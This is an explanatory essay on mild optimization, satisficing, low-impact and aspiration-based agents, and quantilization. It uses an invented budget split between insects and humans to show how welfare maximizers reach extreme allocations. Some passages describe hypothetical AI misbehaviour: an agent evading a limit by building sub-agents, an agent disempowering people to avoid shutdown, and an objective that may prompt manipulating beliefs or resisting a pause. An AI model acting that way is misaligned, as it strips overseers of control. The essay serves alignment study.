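# Mild optimization and quantilization applied to impartial welfare objectives

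## Why an impartial objective can lead to extreme allocations

An impartial welfare objective is a goal that adds up the welfare of all beings that can feel pleasure or pain, with no extra weight for species or closeness. A being's welfare is how well or badly things go for it. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. A powerful AI that maximizes this total may choose an extreme allocation, which gives nearly all resources to one class of beings. It may favor whichever beings are most numerous and take the fewest resources to help, such as insects, and leave humans with next to nothing, even though whoever gave it the objective might have expected it to look after both animals and people.

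Researchers have proposed mild optimization to keep AI systems from pushing a goal too far. It means deliberately limiting how hard a system pursues its objective. The best-known formal version is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the best-scoring part of a range of ordinary behaviour. Whether this would help prevent an extreme allocation between animals and humans depends on what causes it.

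### Moral weight

Adding up welfare across species requires a common scale. The moral weight of a kind of being is how much one unit of benefit to such a being counts relative to one unit for a human. A weight below 1 need not violate impartiality. Suppose units are measured on each being's own scale, from the worst state it can be in to the best. One unit for an insect may then contain less feeling than one unit for a human, and the weight corrects for this difference so that equal amounts of welfare still count equally.

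Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* assumes that welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experience. It estimates the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species (the distance between the best and worst states a member of each species can be in) as fractions of the human range. Suppose a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's. A reform that moves a hen from halfway down the bad half of its range to a quarter of the way down, for one year, is then worth 0.025 of a year of human life in full health.

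The project's median estimates, which account for the chance that the animal feels nothing, are 0.332 for chickens, 0.071 for bees, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. Rethink Priorities calls these numbers placeholders, and the low end of the estimate is zero for all three insects. The estimates compare intensity of feeling at a given moment. Comparing whole lives also requires accounting for lifespan, so the bee estimate does not mean that fourteen bees equal one person.

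### Why the maximum lies at a corner

Suppose an agent has a fixed budget and gives a share x to small animals and the rest to humans. Spending the whole budget on humans would help 1,000 people by one unit each. Spending it all on animals would help a billion of them by one unit each, at a moral weight of 0.0001. This weight is cautious, at a twentieth of the silkworm estimate. These figures and the calculations from them are invented for illustration.

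The total is W(x) = 1,000(1 − x) + 100,000x, which simplifies to W(x) = 1,000 + 99,000x.

| Share to animals (x) | Humans helped | Animals helped | Total W(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 100 million | 10,900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 million | 50,500 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 900 million | 90,100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 billion | 100,000 |

The slope is 99,000 at every x. Moving one more percent of the budget to the animals always takes help from ten people and adds 990 to the total, whether those ten are the first to lose help or the last. Because the trade never gets worse, a maximizer (an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score on its objective) sets x = 1.

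Any linear sum over a fixed budget reaches its maximum at a corner, where one class of beings receives everything. Even with twenty classes, the whole budget goes to the class with the highest weighted benefit per unit of money, however narrow its lead.

Adjusting the weight does not produce a moderate division either. In the example, the animals get everything if the weight is above one in a million, and the humans get everything if it is below. At exactly one in a million, every split scores the same.

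Real spending usually has diminishing returns because the easiest cases come first. The best split then no longer gives one side the whole budget, but it may still come close. If benefits on both sides grow only with the square root of the money spent, the total becomes 1,000√(1 − x) + 100,000√x, and the best split leaves humans about one ten-thousandth of the budget.

### Whether small animals could really outweigh humans

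Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that a vast population of people with lives barely worth living is better, in total, than a smaller population with excellent lives. Jeff Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023) argues that utilitarianism has a similar implication for ants. If we must choose between creating humans and creating ants, and the ants would have more total welfare, then all else equal we should create the ants. The same reasoning extends to beings that are very unlikely to be sentient, such as microbes, if there are enough of them.

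Even if each insect counts for very little, insects could together outweigh humans in an impartial total. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) puts the number of insects at about 10^19 and supposes that each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. Together they would be equivalent to ten trillion humans, compared with an actual human population of about eight billion. The insect count is probably too high. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) also gives a figure of about 10^19, but for all soil arthropods, more than 95 percent of which are mites and springtails. That would leave at most about 5 × 10^17 insects in the strict sense, which at a millionth each could still be equivalent to sixty times the human population.

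Where a budget should go depends on how much welfare a given amount of resources produces, not only on head counts. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, calls this a species' efficiency of welfare production and imagines a "population engineer" who wants the highest total welfare from a finite planet. She should find the most efficient species and fill the world with it as far as she can. In O'Brien's example, a person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food could feed about 600 mice. Even if a human enjoys a meal a hundred times as much as a mouse does, the same food yields six times as much pleasure in mice.

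O'Brien then considers a richer theory of welfare that gives special weight to things like great music and intellectual work. On that theory, humans may be the most efficient species at producing welfare, in which case the best world contains as many humans as possible and very little else. Many readers will prefer this world to the one full of mice, but it is still an extreme allocation.

Sebo thinks that practical considerations will probably keep us from having to prioritize creating insects in the near future. We know little about how to give insects good lives, and many species produce huge numbers of young that die early. Humanity's survival may also matter more for long-run welfare than anything we do for insects now. But he does not think these points are decisive, because our knowledge and power can grow. O'Brien adds that breeding small animals in captivity would avoid much of the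 difficulty.

A highly capable AI could plausibly have the missing knowledge and power. Suppose such a system runs the economy and maximizes an impartial total, with finite land, energy and food. The average soil ant in the data of Rosenberg and colleagues has a dry weight of 0.84 milligrams, or roughly 3 milligrams alive, so one person weighs about as much as twenty million ants. If needs were proportional to body weight, the resources that support one human would support twenty million ants. Small animals burn more energy per gram than large ones, so the real number is lower, though still very large. Unless an ant's moral weight is less than a human's divided by that number, replacing a person with ants raises the total, and the maximum contains no humans. A ban on extinction would only move the maximum to the smallest human population that counts as surviving. The ants could be replaced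 in turn by mites and nematodes, which are smaller still.

This pressure would disappear entirely only if each species' moral weight matched its resource needs. There is no obvious reason why it should, since how intensely a creature can feel and how much it eats are different things, and choosing weights to make them match would be choosing them to get the answer we wanted. The worry does rest on the strong assumption that an AI really maximizes a fixed sum and has the means to act on the result, but it does not require the AI to be malicious or to make a mistake in the arithmetic.

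### Edge instantiation

AI safety researchers know this pattern from cases that don't involve animals. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, names the general pattern, in which the maximum of a plausible-sounding objective tends to lie at an extreme that looks unnatural to the people who wrote the objective. One of its examples is Bill Hibbard's early suggestion that AIs should aim to make humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. Making each smile as small as possible allows the greatest number of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued more generally that when an optimizer maximizes some features of a solution, it tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

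Patching the objective often fails because, with one extreme ruled out, the best remaining option is another extreme. In another of Arbital's examples, an agent has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace because its score keeps rising with the amount of water. When its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents, which build more agents, and the workplace floods again.

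Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a related, older observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy objective, the goal an agent receives in place of what is truly valuable, can track true value closely across ordinary options but diverge from it at the options a strong optimizer would find.

The animal case fits this pattern only in part. Human welfare is already in W(x) at full weight, and it loses out because the same money buys a hundred times more welfare for animals. If something is missing from the objective, it must be something else, such as a claim of fairness or the value of having many kinds of creature. If nothing is missing, the corner is the best outcome. Arbital grants the general point that if human values were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring strategy would be what we really wanted.

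### Two readings of the corner, and two responses

There are two ways to interpret x = 1. Either the result is absurd enough to refute the objective that produced it, or the objective is right and we have learned something surprising about what matters. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong present both interpretations and don't choose between them.

Sebo leans towards the second reading, at least in theory. He points out that self-interest, bias towards our own species and a poor feel for large numbers would make the conclusion seem wrong to us even if it were correct. In a later essay, *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024), he rejects the view that humans always take priority. Humans may have a greater capacity for welfare, and our lives are more closely connected with one another's, but he expects that these reasons will not always justify putting humans first.

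Someone who favours the first reading must explain what is wrong with the sum. One possible explanation is that no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a very large benefit to one individual. This principle explains why many people would save a life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, and it would prevent insects from outweighing humans. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, tests it by imagining a species whose members can gain a million times as much as any human. The principle implies that we should save one such creature rather than give a billion people the greatest benefits a human can have, although the people would gain a thousand times as much in total. Lohmar rejects the principle for this reason. Other objections to the sum remain, including those based on rights and on the idea that a better total does not always make for a better world.

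A designer can respond by changing the objective or by changing how hard the agent optimizes it. Changing the objective could mean adopting a richer theory of welfare, adding the values that the sum leaves out, or capping moral weight, which limits how much a class of beings can count. Mild optimization leaves the objective as it stands and has the agent optimize it less aggressively. Among the ways to escape his conclusion, Sebo lists a moral counterpart to this approach, which is to deny that we must always bring about the best world. A designer can use mild optimization without first deciding which reading of the corner is correct. But if the second reading is correct, every percent of the budget held back from the animals in the example gives up 990 units of real welfare.

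## What mild optimization is, and what it is not

Mild optimization limits optimization pressure, which is how strongly an agent selects for a high score compared with unselected behaviour. The usual example is an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer might fill the galaxy with pink cars or work forever to raise its score by tiny amounts. The term describes behaviour that designers want, and there is no agreed formula for it. Several simpler ideas fail to produce this behaviour, even though they sound as if they would.

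To see the difference in the running example, suppose an agent has to gain at least 5,000 units of welfare for the animals. Spending 5 percent of the budget on them (x = 0.05) is enough. This helps 50 million animals and still helps 950 of the 1,000 humans. Whoever set the task would expect a split close to this one. The question is which rules would still let the agent choose x = 1, where the animals gain 100,000 units and the humans gain nothing. Like the example, the calculations below are illustrative.

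### Bounded utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number. One way to keep a maximizer from overdoing a task is to cap this function. For example, it could be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing.

A ceiling on the utility of success doesn't limit the resources an agent will use to secure it, because the agent can never be quite certain of success. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car beats one with a probability of 0.999, and the agent can nearly always do something more to raise the probability, such as painting a spare car in case the first is stolen. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes success slightly more likely, that plan has the highest expected utility.

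In the example, let utility be 1 if the animals gain at least 5,000 units and 0 otherwise. If spending had certain results, every budget share from 0.05 upwards would give a utility of 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a share of 0.05 to a share of 1. Now suppose the animal program's effectiveness is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice what was planned. Five percent of the budget still produces 5,000 units on average, but the chance of reaching the target is only one half. For any share x above 0.025, the chance is 1 − 0.025/x.

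| Share to animals (x) | Humans helped | Chance that animals gain at least 5,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 950 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 750 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 97.5% |

The chance of success rises all the way to x = 1, so the agent chooses x = 1. The second half of the budget takes help from 500 people and adds 2.5 percentage points to that chance. The agent makes the same choice if the target includes humans again. The 5 percent split produces a total W of 5,950, and the agent's chance of reaching at least that total is also highest at x = 1, at about 97 percent.

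### Satisficing

Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people search until they find something good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that reaching the threshold changes what the agent does next, so satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to optimizing. The paper studies a learning rule that values each action by multiplying its share of past trials by how far it exceeds or falls short of the threshold. Once an action clears the threshold, further trials raise its value and the agent tends to settle on it. If every action falls short, the most-tried ones score worst and the agent keeps looking, so it never settles if the threshold is too high.

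An AI that plans ahead can apply the threshold to expected results and accept any plan with an expected gain of at least 5,000 units for the animals. This is better than a bounded utility function because it allows the agent to stop at x = 0.05. But it also allows the agent to choose x = 1, where the expected gain is twenty times the threshold.

The outcome then depends on how the agent searches. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a satisficer as an agent that takes the first action above the threshold. Such an agent stops at 5 percent if it tries shares from zero upwards in steps of one percentage point, but at 100 percent if it starts from the top. An agent that picks at random among all acceptable shares gives the animals 52.5 percent of the budget on average, and about one time in ten it leaves humans with less than a tenth. A satisficer could also meet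 the threshold by building a maximizer.

A stricter threshold makes the problem worse. If the agent must have a 95 percent chance of reaching 5,000 units, it has to give the animals at least half the budget, as the table shows.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options, and satisficers to perform much worse than ordinary agents, because the limit on optimization applies to all of an agent's planning. It therefore doubts that either improves safety enough to justify the lost performance. The tradeoff is especially poor for plain satisficing, which weakens performance without ruling out the extreme allocation.

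### Low impact

A low-impact agent tries to do its task while changing as little else as possible. Designers usually penalize the agent for departing from a baseline, such as the world in which it does nothing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that two established versions of this penalty measure what the agent's actions foreclose from the agent's own perspective, rather than in terms of what humans can still do.

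Mild optimization limits how hard an agent optimizes, whereas low impact limits the size of its side effects. An agent can optimize as hard as it can for low impact. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the impact penalty above the task, so the agent turns to its task only after minimizing the penalty. The paper proves that any policy that sometimes incurs more than the minimum penalty is worse than some policy that never does.

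Suppose the baseline in the running example is that humans receive the whole budget. If the 5,000 units are a firm requirement and results are certain, an agent that minimizes its impact chooses x = 0.05, as intended. If low impact ranks above the task, it chooses x = 0 and the animals get nothing. A designer could instead subtract a penalty of λx from the chance of success in the table. With λ = 1 the best share is about 0.16, but with λ at 0.025 or below it is 1, so a low-impact agent can still choose the extreme allocation if its penalty is too weak.

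A strong penalty on side effects has its own problems. Fifty million better-fed insects may eat more plants and leave more young, and an agent that has to drive its side effects towards zero would have reason to track and suppress all these consequences, which could become a vast project. It would also have a strong incentive to exploit any flaw in the way the designer measures impact. A milder agent would reduce its impact to a fairly low level and stop there. Mild optimization also needs to be paired with low impact, because an agent that doesn't search very hard may still come across a drastic plan that is easy to find.

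### Aspiration-based designs

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, goes further than satisficing by dropping the assumption that more is better. Its agents aim for target ranges, which the project calls aspirations. For example, an AI managing the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. In an orchard, a maximizer picks as many apples as it can and a satisficer picks at least ten, while an agent with an aspiration of ten picks ten on average.

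The task in the running example then becomes "the animals gain 5,000 units", or perhaps between 4,000 and 6,000. Choosing x = 1 outright fails because it overshoots the target by 95,000 units.

Most tasks take many steps, so the agent has to know at each one what it is still aiming for. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, describe a method for an agent that has a model of how its world works. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each situation and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

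1. It sets a target for each available action. This is the current target if the action can meet it on average, or otherwise the nearest value the action allows.
2. It picks one action with a target at or below the current one and another with a target at or above it. It chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the current target.
3. It acts and sees what happens. If the action's target lay a quarter of the way up the range of totals for that action, the new target lies a quarter of the way up the range for the new situation.

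In an example from Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, a household robot has a target of bringing home 2.5 apples on average. The bus reaches the market in time on two trips out of three, and the robot can then buy either three apples or six. Taking the bus therefore yields between 2 and 4 apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the robot arrives in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. If it arrives too late, the target is zero. Two thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, so the average matches the original target. They prove that this method always meets the original target on average, provided that the model is correct and the target was achievable.

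However, the proof covers only the average. An agent can also give the animals an average of 5,000 units by choosing x = 1 with a probability of 5 percent and x = 0 otherwise. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer warn that an agent with a target for the average global temperature could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, which would be "catastrophic for safety". They intend their algorithm to use moderate actions, but the second step does not specify which two actions to choose, so the agent could still randomize between x = 0 and x = 1.

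Adding a target for humans doesn't necessarily remove the danger. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A designer could use this to require that humans keep at least 900 units on average, but the gamble would still pass, because they keep 950 on average. The extended method can also limit the probability of an event. Requiring the chance that humans lose more than half their help to stay below 1 percent would rule out the 5 percent gamble, but not one with a probability under that limit. The designer has to anticipate this danger and write the limit into the goal.

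The project's broader answer is to use the freedom that a modest target leaves. There is often only one way to maximize a quantity but many ways to bring it to a given level, so the agent can look for a safe one. For example, it could prefer plans whose results vary little. The gamble has a standard deviation of about 21,800 units, while always giving 5 percent has none if the program works as planned. The agent could also stay close to the way humans do similar tasks, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could throw the world into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, for much the same reason that impact shouldn't be minimized. They suggest choosing actions at random with odds that favour safer ones, which makes the gamble less likely but doesn't rule it out.

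Criteria that work are also hard to find. In another of the project's examples, an agent has a week to bring home fourteen apples and can pick at most six a day. A rule meant to keep it away from extreme targets made it pick six on each of the first two days. A similar rule made it pick nothing for four days and then hurry at the end. Under both rules, the agent looked only one step ahead.

### What the project has tested

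The first experiments used agents that learn by trial and error. In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) began with a parameter that set each choice at a fixed point between the worst action and the best. The parameter did not reliably predict the overall result. In one small environment, setting it halfway produced only a quarter of the maximum.

They then gave the agents a target for the total. Subtracting each reward from the target can leave an impossible remainder: an agent with a target of 10 that happens to get 15 would need −5 from then on. Rescaling the target avoids this in theory, but the agents struggled to learn it. Early results were promising in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with noisy payoffs, but weaker in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments laid out in squares. With ten times as much training, a later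 version did as well as subtraction in the bandits and a boat-racing game, but still did poorly at crossing an empty room.

Dumas and Heitzig explain that a maximizer only has to identify the best action, whereas an agent with an exact target has to accurately predict how much reward each action will bring. Some of their agents underestimated the rewards, took the highest-reward actions early and overshot the target, then avoided rewards to bring the total back down.

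This matters for animal welfare because the estimates are so uncertain. Suppose the agent believes that an animal's moral weight is a twentieth of the figure in the example. The whole budget would then produce 5,000 units for the animals by its estimate, so it spends it all on them (x = 1) to meet its modest target exactly. As long as the target is reachable, the agent spends more on animals the less it thinks each one counts. A maximizer of the total would eventually switch to humans as the animals' weight fell.

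The project later turned to planning with a known model of the world, where the methods worked better. Dima and colleagues ran their algorithm on randomly generated decision trees, and the work needed to set it up seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of quantities with targets. This is encouraging for larger problems, but the experiment measured computing effort, not safety. *Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as exploratory and without clear conclusions so far.

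Heitzig's more recent work returns to softened maximization. In Heitzig and Potham, the AI chooses actions at random, with better odds for those that leave humans more able to achieve a wide range of possible goals. A single setting adjusts its choices from purely random towards full maximization. The objective covers only human power, so it doesn't weigh animals against people. A forerunner, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), reports that such an objective may still give an AI reasons to manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes to resist a pause. The paper leaves open whether this would be bad, since the AI would do these things only when they increase human power overall.

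### Conflict over a modest goal

Critics of mild optimization object that an agent can come into conflict with people without maximizing anything. Suppose its goal is only a few trillion paperclips, and people would shut it down if they knew. The surest way to reach that goal may be to take away their power to interfere. In the running example, the people who lose their help might try to take back the 5 percent, which would give the agent a reason to stop them.

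The project's members agree that avoiding maximization is only one part of making AI safe. They think an AI gets its goals from the people who give it tasks, so a conflict over goals is ultimately a conflict between people. They also think the AI should refuse tasks that clash with what others want. They suggest that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. They are also working on ways to measure how much power an agent holds at each step, so that it can prefer plans that leave it with less.

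This would help with the trillions of paperclips, but it leaves a lot to whoever screens the tasks. Even the 5 percent split takes help away from fifty people, who may well object. If one group's objection is enough to block a task, the animals get nothing. If it isn't, someone has to decide how much human loss a gain for animals can justify.

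## Quantilization and its guarantee

An agent with an exact target for the animals can still gamble between x = 0 and x = 1, because its odds don't have to reflect what people ordinarily do. A quantilizer also chooses at random, but it takes its odds from a reference distribution, which assigns a probability to each option in a range of ordinary behaviour.

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilization in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 workshop paper she wrote while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. MIRI's summary of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor wanted to limit such damage without having to list every form it could take. The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong,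 a forum about AI and rationality, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Its main attraction is a proof about how much harm it can do.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs an objective, a reference distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then follows these steps:

1. It takes the options in the reference distribution, each with its probability. These could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
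2. It works out the expected score of each option on the objective.
3. It ranks the options from best to worst.
4. It goes down the ranking and adds up the reference probabilities until they reach q.
5. It picks at random among the options it has counted, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Often only part of the last option's probability fits within q, and the agent counts only that part. Suppose there are four plans, with reference probabilities of 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent from best to worst, and q is 0.1. The best plan takes up 5 of the 10 percentage points, and 5 of the second plan's 15 points fill the rest. The quantilizer therefore picks each of these two plans half the time and never picks the others.

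With q = 1, the agent copies the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among options in the reference distribution. A designer can approximate a quantilizer by sampling. For q = 0.01, the agent could draw 1,000 plans from the reference distribution and pick one of the best ten at random.

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, but its threshold is a place in the ranking of options rather than a fixed score. As a result, a quantilizer rarely chooses an extreme option such as x = 1 if people hardly ever would, while a satisficer's odds of choosing it depend on how it searches.

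### The bound on hidden cost

Write D(a) for the probability of option a in the reference distribution, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's results and starts from this inequality:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. An option that lies fully inside the top fraction has probability D(a)/q, and an option below it has probability zero. The option at the edge has probability less than D(a)/q if only part of it fits.

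Now suppose each option has a hidden cost c(a), which is harm that the objective leaves out, such as the market crash. If c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides of the inequality by it and adding up over all options gives:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, as described by the reference distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the hidden cost consists of or which options carry it.

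The proof fails if hidden costs can be negative, meaning that some options are better than they look. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden cost of 100 units and the other half have a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, so a bound of a hundred times that average is also zero. But if the objective ranks the costly plans higher, a quantilizer loses 100 units every time. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

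Carey extends the bound to cases where hidden benefits exist but are bounded. Suppose ordinary behaviour loses at most k units on average through things the objective leaves out, and no option has a hidden benefit above b. Then the quantilizer's true result is, on average, at least its score minus k/q minus b(1 − q)/q. The last term is needed because hidden benefits in ordinary behaviour can offset hidden costs, so the average may look harmless even if some options are harmful.

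This term can be very large for an objective that includes animals, because the objective's moral weight for them may be too low. The running example uses a weight of 0.0001. If the right figure were 0.002, Rethink Priorities' median estimate for silkworms, giving the animals the whole budget would have a hidden benefit of 1.9 million units. With q = 0.01, the designer would have to subtract about 188 million units from the guarantee, when the highest possible score is 100,000. So the guarantee is useful only to someone who is confident that the objective never badly undervalues a plan.

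### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that a q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any way of choosing that keeps the expected hidden cost at or below 1/q times the reference level, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be.

Suppose a rule makes one option t times likelier than it is in the reference distribution. If only that option has a hidden cost, the rule does t times as much expected hidden harm as ordinary behaviour. To keep this harm within 1/q times the ordinary level for every possible hidden cost, a rule must therefore give each option at most 1/q times its reference probability. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under this limit by giving the top option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next option, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

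The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative and that the designer knows nothing about them except their average under the reference distribution. It also covers only a single decision, and the factors of 1/q can multiply over a series of decisions.

A rule that uses options outside the reference distribution has no bound. Carey explains in the forum post *When to use quantilization* that this affects more than plain maximizers. When options form a continuum, as budget shares do, each exact option has a reference probability of zero, so an agent that always picks one option has no guarantee, even if its score includes a bonus for acting as people do.

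By this standard, an agent that always gives the animals exactly 5 percent is as unsafe as one that always gives them everything, because all the hidden cost might occur at exactly 5 percent. That is implausible, since splits of 5 percent and 5.1 percent surely have similar hidden costs, and a designer who builds in this knowledge can do better than the theorem allows. The theorem is useful for showing what to do when the designer lacks such knowledge.

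Carey also works out which rule is best when the assumptions about hidden costs change:

| What the designer assumes about each option | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It may be far worse than it looks, but not much better | Quantilization |
| It may be far better than it looks, but only so much worse | Full maximization or copying the reference distribution |
| It may be far better or far worse than it looks | Copying the reference distribution |

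Carey thinks the last row fits a fully general, autonomous task, because even the actions in the reference distribution could have complicated effects far into the future. Running an economy would seem to be such a task. Quantilization suits narrower tasks, where a moderate improvement on human performance is enough. It also requires that ordinary behaviour fairly often includes options that do clearly better than average. Otherwise the agent may as well copy the reference distribution.

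### The running example

Suppose people who control such a budget usually give the animals very little. Let the reference distribution have density 99(1 − x)^98, where x is the animals' share. The average share is then 1 percent, and half of all reference plans give less than 0.7 percent. This example does not address whether that is a morally acceptable starting point. The distribution and the results below are invented, like the rest of the example.

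The total W(x) = 1,000 + 99,000x rises with x, so the best-scoring plans are those that give the animals the most. The probability that a reference plan gives more than x is (1 − x)^99. For q = 0.01, the cut-off is the share at which this probability equals 0.01:

1 − x = 0.01^(1/99) ≈ 0.9545

The quantilizer therefore draws from shares above about 4.5 percent. The average share above a cut-off t is 1 − 0.99(1 − t), which comes to 5.5 percent. The same method works for other values of q:

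| q | Cut-off | Average share to animals | Humans helped on average | Average total W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 990 | 1,990 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 967 | 4,243 |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 5.5% | 945 | 6,445 |
| 0.001 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 923 | 8,596 |
| 10^-6 | 13.0% | 13.9% | 861 | 14,756 |
| 1.6 × 10^-30 | 50% | 50.5% | 495 | 50,995 |

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer helps about 55 million animals on average, more than five times as many as ordinary behaviour does, but helps 45 fewer people. It gives the animals more than a tenth of the budget about three times in a thousand. The cut-off reaches half the budget only when q is about 10^-30, because so few reference plans give the animals that much. Here quantilization almost completely prevents the extreme allocation without limiting how much the animals count.

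The bound is also pessimistic in this case. If the hidden cost is proportional to the animals' share, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 does 5.5 times as much hidden harm as ordinary behaviour. It would reach the bound of a hundred times as much only if all the hidden cost lay above the cut-off.

But a maximizer would score 100,000, compared with the quantilizer's 6,445. The maximizer would do better even if the quantilizer had no hidden cost, unless the hidden cost of x = 1 could be more than about 93,600 units. The objective already counts the humans' loss at x = 1 as 1,000 units. A designer who chooses the quantilizer for its guarantee must therefore think that this loss could be more than ninety times as bad as the objective counts it, or that the objective leaves out something else just as large.

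The designer also has to choose q. A smaller q raises both the score and the possible hidden cost, k/q. If ordinary plans have an average hidden cost of about 9.5 units, the guaranteed total is highest at q = 0.01, where it is about 5,500. If that average is 990 units or more, the agent should copy the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, points out that it is unclear how anyone would estimate k in practice.

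### Ranking without stakes

A quantilizer uses the scores only to rank its options. Suppose there are ten times as many animals, so that the whole budget could help ten billion of them. The total becomes W(x) = 1,000 + 999,000x. A larger share for the animals still scores higher, so the ranking stays the same, as do the 4.5 percent cut-off and the 5.5 percent average.

This protects people from errors in the numbers. If a designer overestimated the animals' moral weight by a factor of fifty, or discovered a vast population of mites that the original count missed, the quantilizer's choices would stay the same as long as helping animals still scored higher per unit of money. Square-root returns would hardly change its choices either, because almost no reference plan gives the animals more than the best split would.

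However, the agent also doesn't respond to how much is at stake, even though the objective reflects it. If the larger number of animals is correct, each percent of the budget that goes to humans forgoes ten times as much welfare as before.

The quantilizer shifts help just as far when there is almost nothing to gain. Suppose an animal's moral weight is 1.1 in a million, barely above the one in a million at which animals and humans tie. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer still raises the animals' average share from 1 to 5.5 percent, which takes help from 45 people to increase the total by about 4.5 units. If the weight falls below one in a million, the ranking reverses and the quantilizer draws from the plans least generous to animals, which give them less than about 0.01 percent. This jump is much smaller than a maximizer's, but its direction still depends on the weight.

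The designer can adjust q to the stakes. With ten times as many animals and the same average hidden cost of 9.5 units, the guarantee is highest at a q of about 0.001. The animals' average share then rises from 5.5 to 7.7 percent. So even a designer who responds to the higher stakes gets a moderate split, at least with a reference distribution like this one.

### Selection measured in bits

The fraction q can also be expressed in bits of selection. Keeping the better half of the options takes one bit, and each further halving takes another, so picking from the best fraction q takes log2(1/q) bits. This is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for one in a million. Moving the cut-off to one half in the running example takes 99 bits.

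Some critics use this reading to argue that quantilization adds nothing new. They claim that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits. Limiting an AI's output is an older safety idea, and researchers have generally found it unsatisfactory.

Conversely, an optimizer can do about as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by using only a few more than 6.6 bits. In a numbered list of random samples from the reference distribution, at least one of the first few hundred almost certainly belongs to the best 1 percent. The optimizer can identify that sample by its number, which takes only that many bits.

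For the other direction, suppose the reference distribution covers all possible plans and favours those with short descriptions. An n-bit plan then has a probability of roughly 2^−n. If q is set to that probability, the quantilizer will pick the best such plan or one that scores at least as well, so it can match the optimizer.

The second half of the argument depends on that choice of reference distribution. A plan can be easy to describe and still be something people would almost never do. "Give the animals everything" takes four words, yet in the running example a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has practically no chance of doing it or anything close to it. So the criticism doesn't apply to every quantilizer, but it does show that the safety comes from the reference distribution. Choosing at random from all simple plans would not be safe, because extreme allocations tend to be simple to describe.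 A reference distribution that favours simplicity could easily give one of them a probability of one in a thousand, which corresponds to only about ten bits.

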